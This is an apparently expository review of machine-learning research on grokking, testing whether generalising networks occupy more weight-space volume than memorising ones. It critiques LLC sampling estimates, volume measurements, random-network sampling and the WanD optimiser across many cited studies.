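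Notsawo and colleagues ran a larger version with 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. The L1 penalty eventually recovered all 100 numbers. Weight decay caused an abrupt change in test error, but training ended at a wrong answer. In this model, the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm fits the training data but does not generalise.

A volume measured under a Gaussian prior would not explain this result any better, because the model is linear and its posterior is a Gaussian centred on the same solution that weight decay finds. The result counts against both accounts as universal rules.

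The architecture can change which solution weight decay prefers. If a model computes each number a as a product of two weights, uv, the smallest value of u² + v² for a given a is 2|a|, so weight decay on u and v acts as an L1 penalty on a. A prediction that training finds the smallest-norm solution is therefore specific to a particular set of weights in a particular architecture, and that solution need not be the simplest function.

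### Compressed description length

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) argues that the norm of a network's weights is only a rough measure of its complexity. If a weight ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/1,024, it can store 10 bits of information. Halving that range with the same step size still leaves 9 bits. Weight decay limits the range of the weights but does not stop a network from storing information in their fine detail.

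They instead measure how far they can compress a network. They replace its weight matrices with lower-rank approximations, round the weights to a grid and compress the result with an ordinary file compressor. They try many combinations of these settings and keep the smallest file whose network has a loss within a chosen tolerance of the original.

DeMoss and colleagues measured the compressed size of transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The size rose as regularised networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Unregularised networks never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. The rise and fall appeared at several tolerances for how much compression could change the loss. The main results used a tolerance of 1, which is fairly loose given that guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7.

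These results show that description length tracks generalisation, but not that it causes generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues' regulariser combined a penalty on the number of directions each matrix uses, random noise in the weights and ordinary weight decay. The unregularised networks could have failed because softmax collapse stopped their learning, so their failure doesn't show that they needed a simplicity penalty.

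### Is any of this evidence for volume?

None of these experiments measured volume. Grokking without weight decay fits the volume account, which predicts that networks prefer the same algorithm with or without weight decay. But Prieto and colleagues used full-batch training, which has no random noise to move a network into a larger region. Training could still reach larger regions from more of the possible starting weights, though this would not explain why generalisation comes late.

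Slingshots might replace that noise, since each one moves the network a long way through weight space. If generalising solutions filled most of the low-loss volume, we might expect large jumps to land near them often. The rising test accuracy in Liu and colleagues' division runs fits this idea, but the drop from 61% to 23% in Barron and colleagues' run does not.

Lyle and colleagues' results are more compatible with the basin volume explanation. Gradient descent cannot settle along a direction whose curvature is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a high learning rate forces it out of narrow basins. Lyle and colleagues suggest a similar escape when they discuss networks that learn from new data. However, the curvature limit for Adam is more complicated, and they did not measure basin width before and after grokking.

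DeMoss and colleagues came closest to measuring basin width. If a network still works after they round its weights to a coarse grid, its low-loss region extends at least as far as the rounded weights. But rounding tests only one displacement from the trained network, and the compressed size also depends on patterns in the weights that are unrelated to volume. The noise in their regulariser favours wide basins more directly, because it penalises any solution that needs precise weights. They always combined the noise with weight decay, so its separate effect is unknown.

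Even Varma and colleagues' reply doesn't rule out basin volume as an explanation. Their list of possible sources of implicit regularisation cites *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, in which noise drives training towards broad minima. If this noise provides the regularisation when there is no weight decay, volume would partly explain grokking in that setting, and grokking should become faster as the noise increases, at least up to a point.

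## Measurements of volume around trained networks

The experiments on weight decay did not measure volume. Two methods estimate it around a trained network's weights. One samples nearby weight settings and records how much the loss rises. This gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent that describes how fast a basin's volume shrinks as the tolerated loss goes to zero. The other moves the weights in random directions until the network's behaviour changes. Each method covers only the region around one network, so neither gives the total volume of all memorising or all generalising solutions.

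### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Lau and colleagues start Langevin sampling at the trained weights w*. The sampler draws weights with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)||w − w*||²),

where L is the training loss, n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the loss restrains the sampler. The last term, with strength γ, pulls the sampler back towards w*. The estimate is

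λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

A single weight u with loss ½hu² shows why this works. Without the pull, the samples of u have variance 1/(nβh), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ) above its minimum. The estimate is then ½ for any positive curvature h, which is the correct LLC for one curved direction, and a flat direction adds nothing to it.

The pull stops the sampler from wandering into another basin, but it also distorts the estimate. It reduces the variance to 1/(nβh + γ), so the direction adds only

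½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

If nβh is far below γ, a curved direction contributes almost as little to the estimate as a flat one. When this holds for most directions, the estimate is roughly nβ/(2γ) times the Hessian trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The estimate then mostly measures ordinary curvature, although the LLC is meant to capture information that curvature doesn't provide.

This error probably affected a test in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, where Lakkapragada (2025) estimated the LLC of polynomials fitted to 500 points. If the data determine every coefficient, the LLC is half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. Lakkapragada suggests that different coefficients can give the same function on a narrow range, but two different polynomials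 cannot agree on a whole interval. A more likely reason is that high powers hardly affect the output. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ never exceeds a millionth, so changing its coefficient barely changes the loss that the sampler uses. The method did better on products of two low-rank matrices, where the fitted curve's coefficients were 13 to 14% below the exact ones.

The sampler can also fail. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices without nonlinear units, because theory gives their exact LLCs. Some runs diverged, even though they discarded the first 90% of each run to let the sampler settle. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. But *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers and found that their errors depend on the kind of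 solution. Two adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the LLC at ordinary points but only mildly at more degenerate ones. Another sampler underestimated it at the degenerate points. If a generalising network is more degenerate than a memorising one, such errors could create or exaggerate a difference between them.

### Measuring how far the weights can move

Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the network's output probabilities have changed by a set amount. This amount is usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In a network with N weights, the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. They weight the region by the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights, which keeps its volume finite.

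Measuring the distance to the region's edge in random directions nearly always underestimates its volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume depends on the product of the radii, so a sphere of equal volume has a radius of √10, or about 3.2. But almost every random direction lies partly along the short axes, so the measured distance is about 1.4. With 1,000 weights, using that distance as the sphere's radius underestimates the volume by about 350 orders of magnitude.

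The average over all directions would be correct, but it depends on rare directions that a sample of 100 or 1,000 will almost certainly miss. Large overestimates are extremely unlikely, so Scherlis and Belrose treat each estimate as a lower bound. To raise the bound, they use Adam's running record of gradient sizes to find flatter directions, sample those more often, and correct for the uneven sampling. The true volume may still be much larger. The method also counts only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region, so it misses curved valleys.

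In a quadratic basin, the curvature along a typical random direction is close to the average curvature. Without the correction for flatter directions, this method therefore also nearly measures the Hessian trace. This may explain why Scherlis and Belrose found that local volume grew roughly as the tolerance to the power N/2, as if the networks had no degenerate directions, whereas LLC estimates are usually lower than N/2. They suggest that KL divergence or the Gaussian weighting is responsible. But doubling the tolerance multiplies r by √2 in every direction that is even slightly curved, so the method would also give N/2 for a quadratic basin with many flat directions.

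### The LLC during grokking

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC while networks learned addition modulo 53. The networks had 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs and trained on 40% of the possible sums (about 1,124), with squared loss and weak weight decay. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose after the networks had memorised the training set, peaked, and then fell as test accuracy climbed. The estimates used only training examples, but they showed a change that training accuracy did not.

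The same pattern appeared with other moduli, widths, learning rates and decay strengths. Higher learning rates gave lower peaks and shorter delays before generalisation. Cullen and colleagues suggest that high learning rates steer training away from sharp regions with a high LLC, though they stress that this is an interpretation and that they did not derive it from their theory.

The Hessian trace followed the LLC closely until the end of grokking. After that, the LLC kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace rose again. Cullen and colleagues infer that the network was still becoming simpler, while the loss was becoming steeper along the directions that still affected it.

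The sampler settings may account for much of this. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a direction counts fully only if its curvature is far above 5/30, or about 0.17. If most curvatures are far below that, the estimate is about three times the trace, so the two curves should move together. They can diverge when the curvature becomes concentrated in a few directions. For example, 100 directions with a curvature of 0.01 have a total trace of 1 and add 2.8 to the estimate, while one direction with a curvature of 2 has twice the trace but adds only 0.46. The late divergence is therefore good evidence that the curvature became more concentrated, but weaker evidence that the true LLC fell.

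The sampling runs may also have been too short. With these settings, the usual Langevin update needs about 2,000 steps to approach the full spread along a flat direction. Each run had 100 settling steps and 600 draws, so if there was one draw per step, it reached only about 30% of the full variance in that direction. When Cullen and colleagues varied γ and the sampler's step size on one trained model, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values. Fixed settings make the networks easier to compare, but the error can still change during training because the curvatures change.

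### Do the formulas predict a fall?

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC of memorising and generalising solutions. In their account, the network first memorises by adjusting its output layer while the hidden units' weights stay close to their random starting values. They give this solution an LLC in the range ½p(2p − 1) to ½pK, where p is the modulus and K is the number of hidden units. They give ½K(3p − 1) for a generic generalising solution, one with no special relations among its units.

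| Solution, with p = 53 and K = 1,024 | Predicted LLC |
|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic | 80,896 |

The predicted LLC is therefore higher for the generalising solution, whereas the basin-selection argument depends on it being lower. The loose lower bound does not explain the gap. The more exact theorem behind the range multiplies p/2 by the number of independent hidden features. With random hidden weights, all 1,024 features are independent, so the predicted LLC for the memorising solution is 27,136.

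The two formulas also cover different layers, since only the output layer varies in the memorising formula, while both layers vary in the generalising formula. A fair comparison would vary both layers in both formulas.

The generic formula also overestimates the LLC for this task, because it assumes that every change in the quadratic functions that the hidden units define affects the loss. There are only 2,809 possible inputs, each a pair of numbers, and the network gives 53 outputs for each, so there are 148,877 output values. The same method of counting takes half the number of independent changes in the outputs, so by this method the LLC cannot exceed about 74,400.

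The experiments used the training loss, for which the limit is lower still. About 1,124 training sums give 59,572 output values, and the limit is half of that, about 29,800. If both layers can vary, the memorising solution's LLC is between 27,136 and 29,800. A generic generalising solution's LLC would be near the top of the same range. The two LLCs would then be nearly equal, so their formulas give no reason to expect a large fall.

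A generalising network could have a much lower LLC if many of its units were redundant. Cullen and colleagues allow for this by replacing K with the number of distinct units. The generalising value drops below 27,136 only if at most 343 of the 1,024 units are distinct. But they found that the final LLC grew in proportion to width, and concluded that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant units added. Both claims could hold if the number of distinct units also grew with width, but they did not count distinct units.

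Other kinds of structure could also lower the LLC. Networks that use the trigonometric algorithm are not generic, because many units share a few frequencies. Cullen and colleagues note that such relations between units can reduce the number of independent directions, but they did not calculate the LLC of this solution. The measured fall may therefore be real even though the formulas do not predict it.

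Even if the fall in the LLC was real, it would have to be large to show that the generalising basin has more volume than all the memorising basins together. There are about 10²⁹⁰⁵ ways to fill in the other 1,685 entries of the table. If each has one memorising basin, and the constants in the free energy are equal, the generalising basin's LLC must be lower by at least about 950. The LLC estimates vary by orders of magnitude, so we can't tell whether the observed fall was large enough.

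### Other estimates on modular addition

A 2023 hackathon project, cited by Lakkapragada and by Cullen and colleagues, compared networks that had learned modular addition with networks that had memorised a random table. For the generalising networks, the estimated LLC grew in proportion to the modulus and was within a factor of two of the theoretical value. For the memorising networks, it grew roughly with the square of the modulus, as does the number of facts to store. The volume account requires this difference, and the comparison does not depend on the order of events in a training run.

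However, the memorising results were most reliable for moduli up to 25, and the moduli for the generalising networks barely overlapped with that range. Wider networks had only slightly higher LLCs, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC grew in proportion to width. One reader could not see where generalisation began in the LLC curve and suggested that the falling training loss might explain the curve's shape. Another asked how many of the flat directions came from dead neurons, which hardly ever respond to an input. Dead neurons lower the LLC whatever algorithm the rest of the network uses.

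Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The hypothesis came from a law in chemistry that the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the height of an energy barrier. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and he estimated the LLC of each of these before and after grokking. The logarithm of the grokking time tended to fall as the free-energy change increased, but a linear fit explained little of the variation.

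Lakkapragada counts this as support, though the formula as printed predicts a positive slope. The test also used the difference in free energy between the two solutions, which does not determine the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work. The analysis leaves out the 332 networks that did not grok, some of which may have had the longest waits.

In a separate test on wave-shaped data, he found that a wide memorising network had a lower LLC than a generalising model, so a low LLC is not a general sign of generalisation. This does not contradict the volume account, because that account compares solutions within one parameter space and the two models had different architectures.

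### A poisoned image classifier

Scherlis and Belrose studied volume in a setting other than grokking, using image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" another by adding a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones.

For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. At around 30,000 steps, its volume dropped below the clean network's, and at about the same time it began to perform much worse on new images. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison first slowed learning, which kept the volume large, and later forced the network to learn a more complicated function. At the end of training, the poisoned network also had the smaller volume when they measured it on ordinary training images, where the two networks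 behaved alike.

This result fits the volume account, since ordinary training led to the solution with more local volume. But poisoning also gives a network more to learn, which tends to reduce volume by itself. In a language model with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose found that local volume fell throughout training, even as the model improved. It would be better to compare the poisoned network with one trained on the same number of extra images with correct labels.

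### Sharp solutions that generalise

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Raymond Fan, Bryce Sandlund and Lin Myat Ko trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the volume around each network using the loss on the same small training set. Extra training images reduced the volume whether their labels were correct or wrong, but those with wrong labels reduced it more.

On handwritten digits, networks trained on 60 images had an average test accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for networks trained on all 60,000. Both fitted the 60 images, but the networks trained on only those images had far more volume around them. The same was true of other image datasets. For a small training set, the solution that generalises best can therefore be much sharper than the one that training finds.

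This is evidence against the idea that flatter solutions always generalise better. It supports the claim that training tends to find large regions, because the sharp solutions existed but training on 60 images did not reach them. It is also consistent with a switch between solutions as the amount of data increases, because adding examples shrank nearly every region, but the regions of networks that had not trained on those examples shrank fastest.

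In modular arithmetic, this pattern did not hold for larger training sets, where networks trained on more data sometimes had more volume than networks trained on less. Fan and colleagues suggest that the smaller regions may be numerous enough to make up for their size, but they did not count them. The volumes also varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes.

Fan and colleagues also measured volume during grokking on arithmetic modulo 97. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the local volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose greatly and the training loss hardly changed. If each estimate reflects the region's true size, this is the opposite of moving from a small memorising basin to a large generalising one.

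Fan and colleagues' result does not directly contradict the fall in LLC that Cullen and colleagues found. Fan and colleagues measured volume at one fixed tolerance, a loss of 0.01, at which the region with the lower LLC can still be smaller. They also used random directions without correcting for flatter ones, so a few directions that became steeper could have reduced the estimate even if many others became flat. The Hessian trace in Cullen and colleagues' networks rose after grokking, which fits this explanation. But it fell during the jump in test accuracy, when Fan and colleagues' volumes were still shrinking, so the two results don't fully agree.

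Other measures of flatness give equally inconsistent results. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), relative flatness stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply as generalisation began. Lower values mean a flatter solution, so this is the opposite of Fan and colleagues' finding. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) intervened on flatness by training networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at the worst nearby point as well as at the current weights. This method found flatter solutions in modular arithmetic, but the paper found no direct link between how flat the final solutions were and whether networks grokked. The paper's main measure was the largest curvature, which describes only one direction, so a link with total volume is still possible.

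### Could a falling norm explain the measurements?

The parameter norm can follow the same path as the LLC. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the norm rose to a peak while networks memorised, then fell under weight decay until they grokked. If the norm did the same in Cullen and colleagues' networks, their LLC curve could be a by-product of weight decay.

This could happen in two ways. The first is an error in the estimate. In the earlier model with two weights and the loss ½(uv − 1)², the true LLC is ½ at every solution, but the curvature u² + v² falls as the weights shrink. With nβ = 30 and γ = 100, the estimate would be about 0.41 at u = 4, v = 0.25 and 0.19 at u = v = 1. By moving the weights from the first solution to the second, weight decay would cut the estimate by more than half without changing the function or the true LLC.

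The second is a real change in the LLC. Suppose a network has a hidden unit that squares its input, and the network does not need this unit. If the unit's output weight is zero but its input weight is not, the unit adds ½ to the LLC. If weight decay shrinks both weights to zero, the loss depends on the square of the output weight times the fourth power of the input weight, and the unit adds only ¼. Weight decay would then lower both the norm and the true LLC by removing units that the network no longer uses.

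| Measurement | Result | Treatment of norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues, grokking | LLC rose, then fell | Not reported, with weight decay on |
| Lakkapragada, before and after grokking | Weak link between free-energy change and delay | Not reported |
| Scherlis and Belrose, poisoned classifier | Poisoned network ended with less volume | Part of the Gaussian measure, but not reported separately |
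| Fan and colleagues, grokking | Volume shrank | Used to scale the perturbations of each layer, but not reported |
| *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, grokking | Network became flatter | Part of the flatness measure |
| *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* | No direct link between flatness and grokking | Also divided curvature by the squared norm |

None of these studies compared memorising and generalising networks at the same norm. In Scherlis and Belrose's study, the poisoned network's region may have been narrower, or it may only have been further from zero, where the Gaussian gives it less weight. In Fan and colleagues' study, a small difference in norm could have a huge effect on volume. If the distance the weights can move stays in proportion to their size, shrinking all the weights by 10% reduces the volume around a network of 100,000 weights by more than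 4,500 orders of magnitude.

Cullen and colleagues could test how much of their result comes from the first kind of error by rescaling the weights of a network that has grokked. Scaling each unit's input and output weights in opposite directions can raise the norm to its level at the LLC peak without changing the function or the true LLC. If the new LLC estimate rose back towards the peak, the original fall in the estimate would mostly reflect the size of the weights. To test for the second kind of effect, they would need to remove the unused units before comparing the networks.

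## Counting the networks that fit the training data

Researchers can compare the total volumes of memorising and generalising solutions, not just the regions around single networks, by drawing networks at random instead of training them with gradient descent. They keep the networks that fit the training set and test how well a typical one performs on new examples. If it does much worse than a trained network, gradient descent itself must bias training towards solutions that generalise better.

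### Guess and check

The simplest method is called guess and check. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives it in four steps:

1. Choose a small tolerance for the training loss.
2. Draw all the weights uniformly at random, without looking at the training set.
3. Compute the training loss.
4. Keep the network if its loss is within the tolerance. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

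For classification, step 4 usually tests whether the network classifies every training example correctly. The share of guesses that pass is an estimate of how much of the weight space fits the data, and the networks that pass are a fair sample of that region.

The expected number of guesses needed to fit the training data rises exponentially with the number of examples. A network that chose between two classes at random would fit all 32 examples in a set about once in four billion guesses. With ten classes and 30 examples, it would succeed once in 10³⁰ guesses.

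Chiang and colleagues therefore tested guess and check on two classes of images at a time, with 2 to 32 training images. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. A network this size can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, yet the guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

The comparison depended on sorting the networks by loss. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides about the work, Chiang, Ni and colleagues explain that they rescaled each layer's weights to a standard norm before computing the loss, then compared guessed and trained networks with similar normalised losses. They say SGD would have done much better without this sorting, because most guessed networks had higher losses.

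A low normalised loss, meaning a low loss at a standard weight norm, requires large margins for the size of the weights, which is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency. Comparing networks with similar normalised losses therefore removes most of the advantage that the norm account expects gradient descent to have. Chiang and colleagues also found that, among networks that fitted the training set, those with lower normalised losses generalised better.

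### The effect of SGD's starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie to the initial weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. These were drawn from between −1 and 1, a wide range for this network. Large weights produce large logits, so the loss is already tiny by the time the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradient almost vanishes, and SGD stops improving the network while the network's margins are still small.

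Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks by guess and check and 2,000 by SGD, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The guessed networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images. The networks trained with SGD averaged 83.6% when they started from the original weights, but 96.3% when they started from the standard smaller ones. Changing the range of the weights did not affect the guess-and-check results, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number rescales the logits without changing the answers.

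Starting SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, to about the level of networks trained in the usual way. Guess and check draws from the whole region that fits the data, so the better networks must fill only a small part of it, and SGD moved from typical solutions to these rarer ones.

None of these runs used weight decay, so the preference must have come from SGD itself. Larger margins could explain part of it, but after one epoch, when the trained and guessed networks had about the same range of normalised losses, the trained networks still generalised better than guessed networks with the same normalised loss. Peleg and Hein normalised the loss here by how sharply the logits respond to changes in the image, rather than by the weight norm.

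Adding depth always hurt the networks found by guess and check and often hurt those trained with SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Adding width helped the SGD-trained networks but barely affected the guessed ones.

### Why more data should help random networks

These experiments used very few examples, and random networks should in theory improve with more data. Suppose a single guess has probability p of computing exactly the right function. That function always fits the training set, so a guess fits with probability at least p. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits n independent examples with probability 0.9ⁿ. Averaged over training sets, the probability that guess and check returns a function at least this bad is therefore at most 0.9ⁿ/p.

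If p is one in a million, this limit is above 1 at 100 examples, which makes it useless, but below one in a thousand at 200. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so a target function can be rare and still be learned. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) uses this idea to prove that typical networks that fit the data generalise when a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels.

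Guess and check is far too slow to test this on a few hundred examples with ten classes, so researchers have borrowed a method that physicists use to count the states of a material.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates the density of states g(A, Q), which is the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. A plain random walk through weight space would spend nearly all its time at the most common combinations of A and Q and never reach the rare ones. The algorithm makes moves to common combinations less likely until the walk visits every combination about equally often.

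Pakman and colleagues used a version for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. It starts with the same estimate of g for every combination and a factor f of about 2.718, then repeats these steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights.
2. Measure the new network's training and test accuracy, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
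4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by f, and add one to its count of visits.
5. When all the visit counts are roughly equal, reset them to zero and replace f with its square root, so that later corrections are finer.

Suppose a million networks have a test accuracy of 20% and ten have 90%. At first, the walk nearly always stays in the large group, but each visit there multiplies that group's estimate by 2.718. After about a dozen extra visits, the estimate is 100,000 times higher than the small group's. The walk then accepts a move back into the large group only about once in 100,000 tries, which offsets that group's greater size. The final estimates give the ratio of the groups' sizes, but not the sizes themselves.

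For networks with continuous weights, g is a volume rather than a number of networks, and its logarithm is the entropy. An early application, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), counted small networks that learned to classify points on a spiral. Among those with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and that accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

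### High-entropy networks

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to four machine learning tasks. They kept each weight within a fixed range so that the volumes were finite, and used a narrower range for wider networks. They then compared the typical network at a given training loss with the network that ordinary training reached at that loss.

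The typical network usually generalised better than one trained with SGD. With 250 training images of handwritten digits, its test accuracy was about 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000.

This is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result, but Yang and colleagues counted networks with a low training loss, while Peleg and Hein accepted any network without training errors. When the weights have a limited range, a network can reach a very low cross-entropy loss only if it produces large margins from weights of that size. Selecting for low loss therefore also selects for efficiency, which may explain some of the benefit that Yang and colleagues attribute to volume.

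### Networks that all have the same norm

Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of data explains the conflict. They estimated the density of states for networks trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They ran several random walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of test accuracy and sometimes swapped networks between walks. For the basic architecture with 600 digits, each walk took more than 450 million steps over about 13 days.

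For the basic architecture, the table compares the most common test accuracy among random networks that make no training errors to the average test accuracy of networks trained by full-batch gradient descent. The last column gives the random network's test error divided by the trained network's.

| Images | Number | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
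| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

These differences cannot come from the norm. The basic network has 75,958 weights, each +1 or −1, so its norm is always √75,958, or about 276. The norm is also fixed in the trained networks, because the training method keeps a continuous copy of each weight but uses only its sign to compute answers. Even at a fixed norm, typical networks that fit 600 digits generalise far better than chance, so generalisation does not require a preference for small weights. Gradient descent also finds better networks than random sampling does, with no difference in norm.

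Networks with the same norm can still differ in efficiency, and those with larger margins may be more common because they tolerate more sign changes in their weights. Pakman and colleagues counted networks by accuracy alone, so we can't tell how much of either result comes from margins.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The gap in percentage points generally shrinks, but both methods also get closer to 100%, which leaves less room for a gap. On digits, the ratio of the random network's errors to the trained network's rises from 1.7 to 2.2, and it also rises between 30 and 600 images in the deeper and wider networks they tested. On clothing, the ratio falls for all three architectures. The trend is therefore convincing for clothing, but for digits it depends on which measure is used.

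The amount of data also can't fully explain the conflict with Yang and colleagues. They found an advantage for typical networks with 250 digits, while Pakman and colleagues found a large disadvantage with 300. SGD scored only 68% in Yang and colleagues' experiment, while gradient descent scored 83% in Pakman and colleagues'. Differences in the networks, their weights, the quality of the training and the choice to count low losses or correct answers may all have contributed.

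To save computing time, Pakman and colleagues limited their density estimates to a range of about ten percentage points around the most common test accuracy. With 300 digits and the basic network, this range was from 62% to about 72%, while gradient descent reached 83%. The trained networks are clearly unusual, but the estimates do not measure how rare they are.

### Counting memorising and generalising transformers

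Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, applied the method to networks that grok. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons, as Nanda and colleagues had, on three tasks modulo 67: x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y. The training set for each task contained half of the 4,489 possible input pairs. With AdamW, the networks grokked on the first task, took longer to generalise on the second and never learned the third.

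Here the sampler moved through continuous weights, so it could use gradients. It treated the weights like particles with momentum and kept a running estimate of entropy for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. It raised the estimate for each combination it visited, and the slope of the estimate then pushed the weights towards combinations it had visited less. Friction and random kicks kept the particles' average speed steady. Zhang and colleagues kept the volume finite by limiting the weights in each layer to a range wide enough to cover the values that normal training reaches. Weights that hit a limit bounced back.

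On the two tasks that the network could learn, the typical network with low training loss generalised well. AdamW first reached networks with equally low training loss but poor test accuracy, which filled far less volume. On the third task, which the network could not learn, the typical network did not generalise. A few networks reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing. The typical network therefore matched what AdamW eventually learned on all three tasks.

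This is the most direct evidence that generalising networks have more volume in a grokking task. It covers the total volume across all the regions the sampler explored, unlike estimates around one network. Within the limits, it treats large and small weights equally, so it does not assume a preference for low norm.

But the norm account would predict the same result. Zhang and colleagues compared volumes at a low cross-entropy loss, which requires large margins. If memorising circuits need more norm to produce those margins, fewer of them fit within the limits. Counting all networks with no training errors, whatever their loss, would reduce this effect.

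### The same count at a fixed norm

Zhang and colleagues repeated the count for x + y in transformers of three widths, fixing the total norm at 30 instead of limiting individual weights. At this norm, AdamW learned without a long delay, and its networks stayed close to the typical ones. The typical networks still generalised slightly better at the same training loss, so their advantage does not depend entirely on differences in norm.

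The sampler could not reach networks with this norm that memorised heavily. This fits Varma and colleagues' finding that storing many examples takes a larger norm than the trigonometric algorithm does. It also suggests that much of the gap in the first experiment came from memorising networks with larger weights, which fixing the norm excluded. Together, the two experiments give some support to both accounts.

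### No barrier in the entropy landscape

Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel argued that grokking is a first-order phase transition, like water freezing. In such a transition, a system has to pass through unlikely states to get from one stable state to another. If such states separated memorising networks from generalising ones, networks with intermediate test accuracy would have less volume than either, so entropy would dip between the two.

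Zhang and colleagues found no such dip. At low training loss, AdamW's path went from poor to good test accuracy without crossing a region of lower entropy. The typical network's test accuracy also changed continuously as the training loss fell, whereas a first-order transition would produce a jump. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Rubin and colleagues reached a different conclusion because the two groups studied different networks and data.

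They instead compare memorising to the formation of glass. When a liquid cools quickly, its molecules get stuck before they settle into a stable arrangement, and the glass then changes very slowly. Similarly, an optimiser can lower the training loss so fast that the gradients become tiny before the network has found a typical solution.

The missing dip does not rule out every barrier. The entropy estimate groups together all networks with the same training loss and test accuracy, even if they are far apart in weight space. A particular memorising network may have no easy path to the networks of intermediate accuracy, however many of those there are. For example, the solutions uv = 1 in the two-weight model form two curves, one with positive weights and one with negative weights. The estimate would group these curves together, although no low-loss path connects them.

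### WanD

If grokking is slow only because the optimiser explores poorly, a better explorer should generalise without the delay. Zhang and colleagues built one from their sampler and called it WanD. It uses only the training loss L, and the weights θ follow

d²θ/dt² = −S′(ln L) ∇ln L + noise − λ dθ/dt,

where S is the running entropy estimate, S′ is its slope and λ sets the friction. The longer WanD stays near one loss, the higher the estimate rises there and the harder it pushes the network towards other losses. An extra term discourages it from returning to high losses. Among networks with the same loss, the noise should lead it to the kinds that fill the most volume.

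On x + y modulo 67, WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as AdamW, but its test accuracy rose with almost no delay after its training accuracy. It used no weight decay and did not limit the weight norm, which rose throughout training to about 175, far above the 30 at which fixing the norm had removed grokking. This is a clear counterexample to *Omnigrok*'s claim that networks generalise only within a narrow range of norms.

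It is weaker evidence against efficiency, because noise can raise the total norm by moving weights that do not affect the answers, and WanD has no weight decay to shrink them again. The network has roughly 200,000 weights, so with a norm of 175 a typical weight has a size of only about 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues argue that entropy is a better definition of efficiency than norm, because an efficient solution leaves more weights free to vary. But they did not compare the logits with the norm in WanD's networks, so they did not test efficiency as Varma and colleagues define it.

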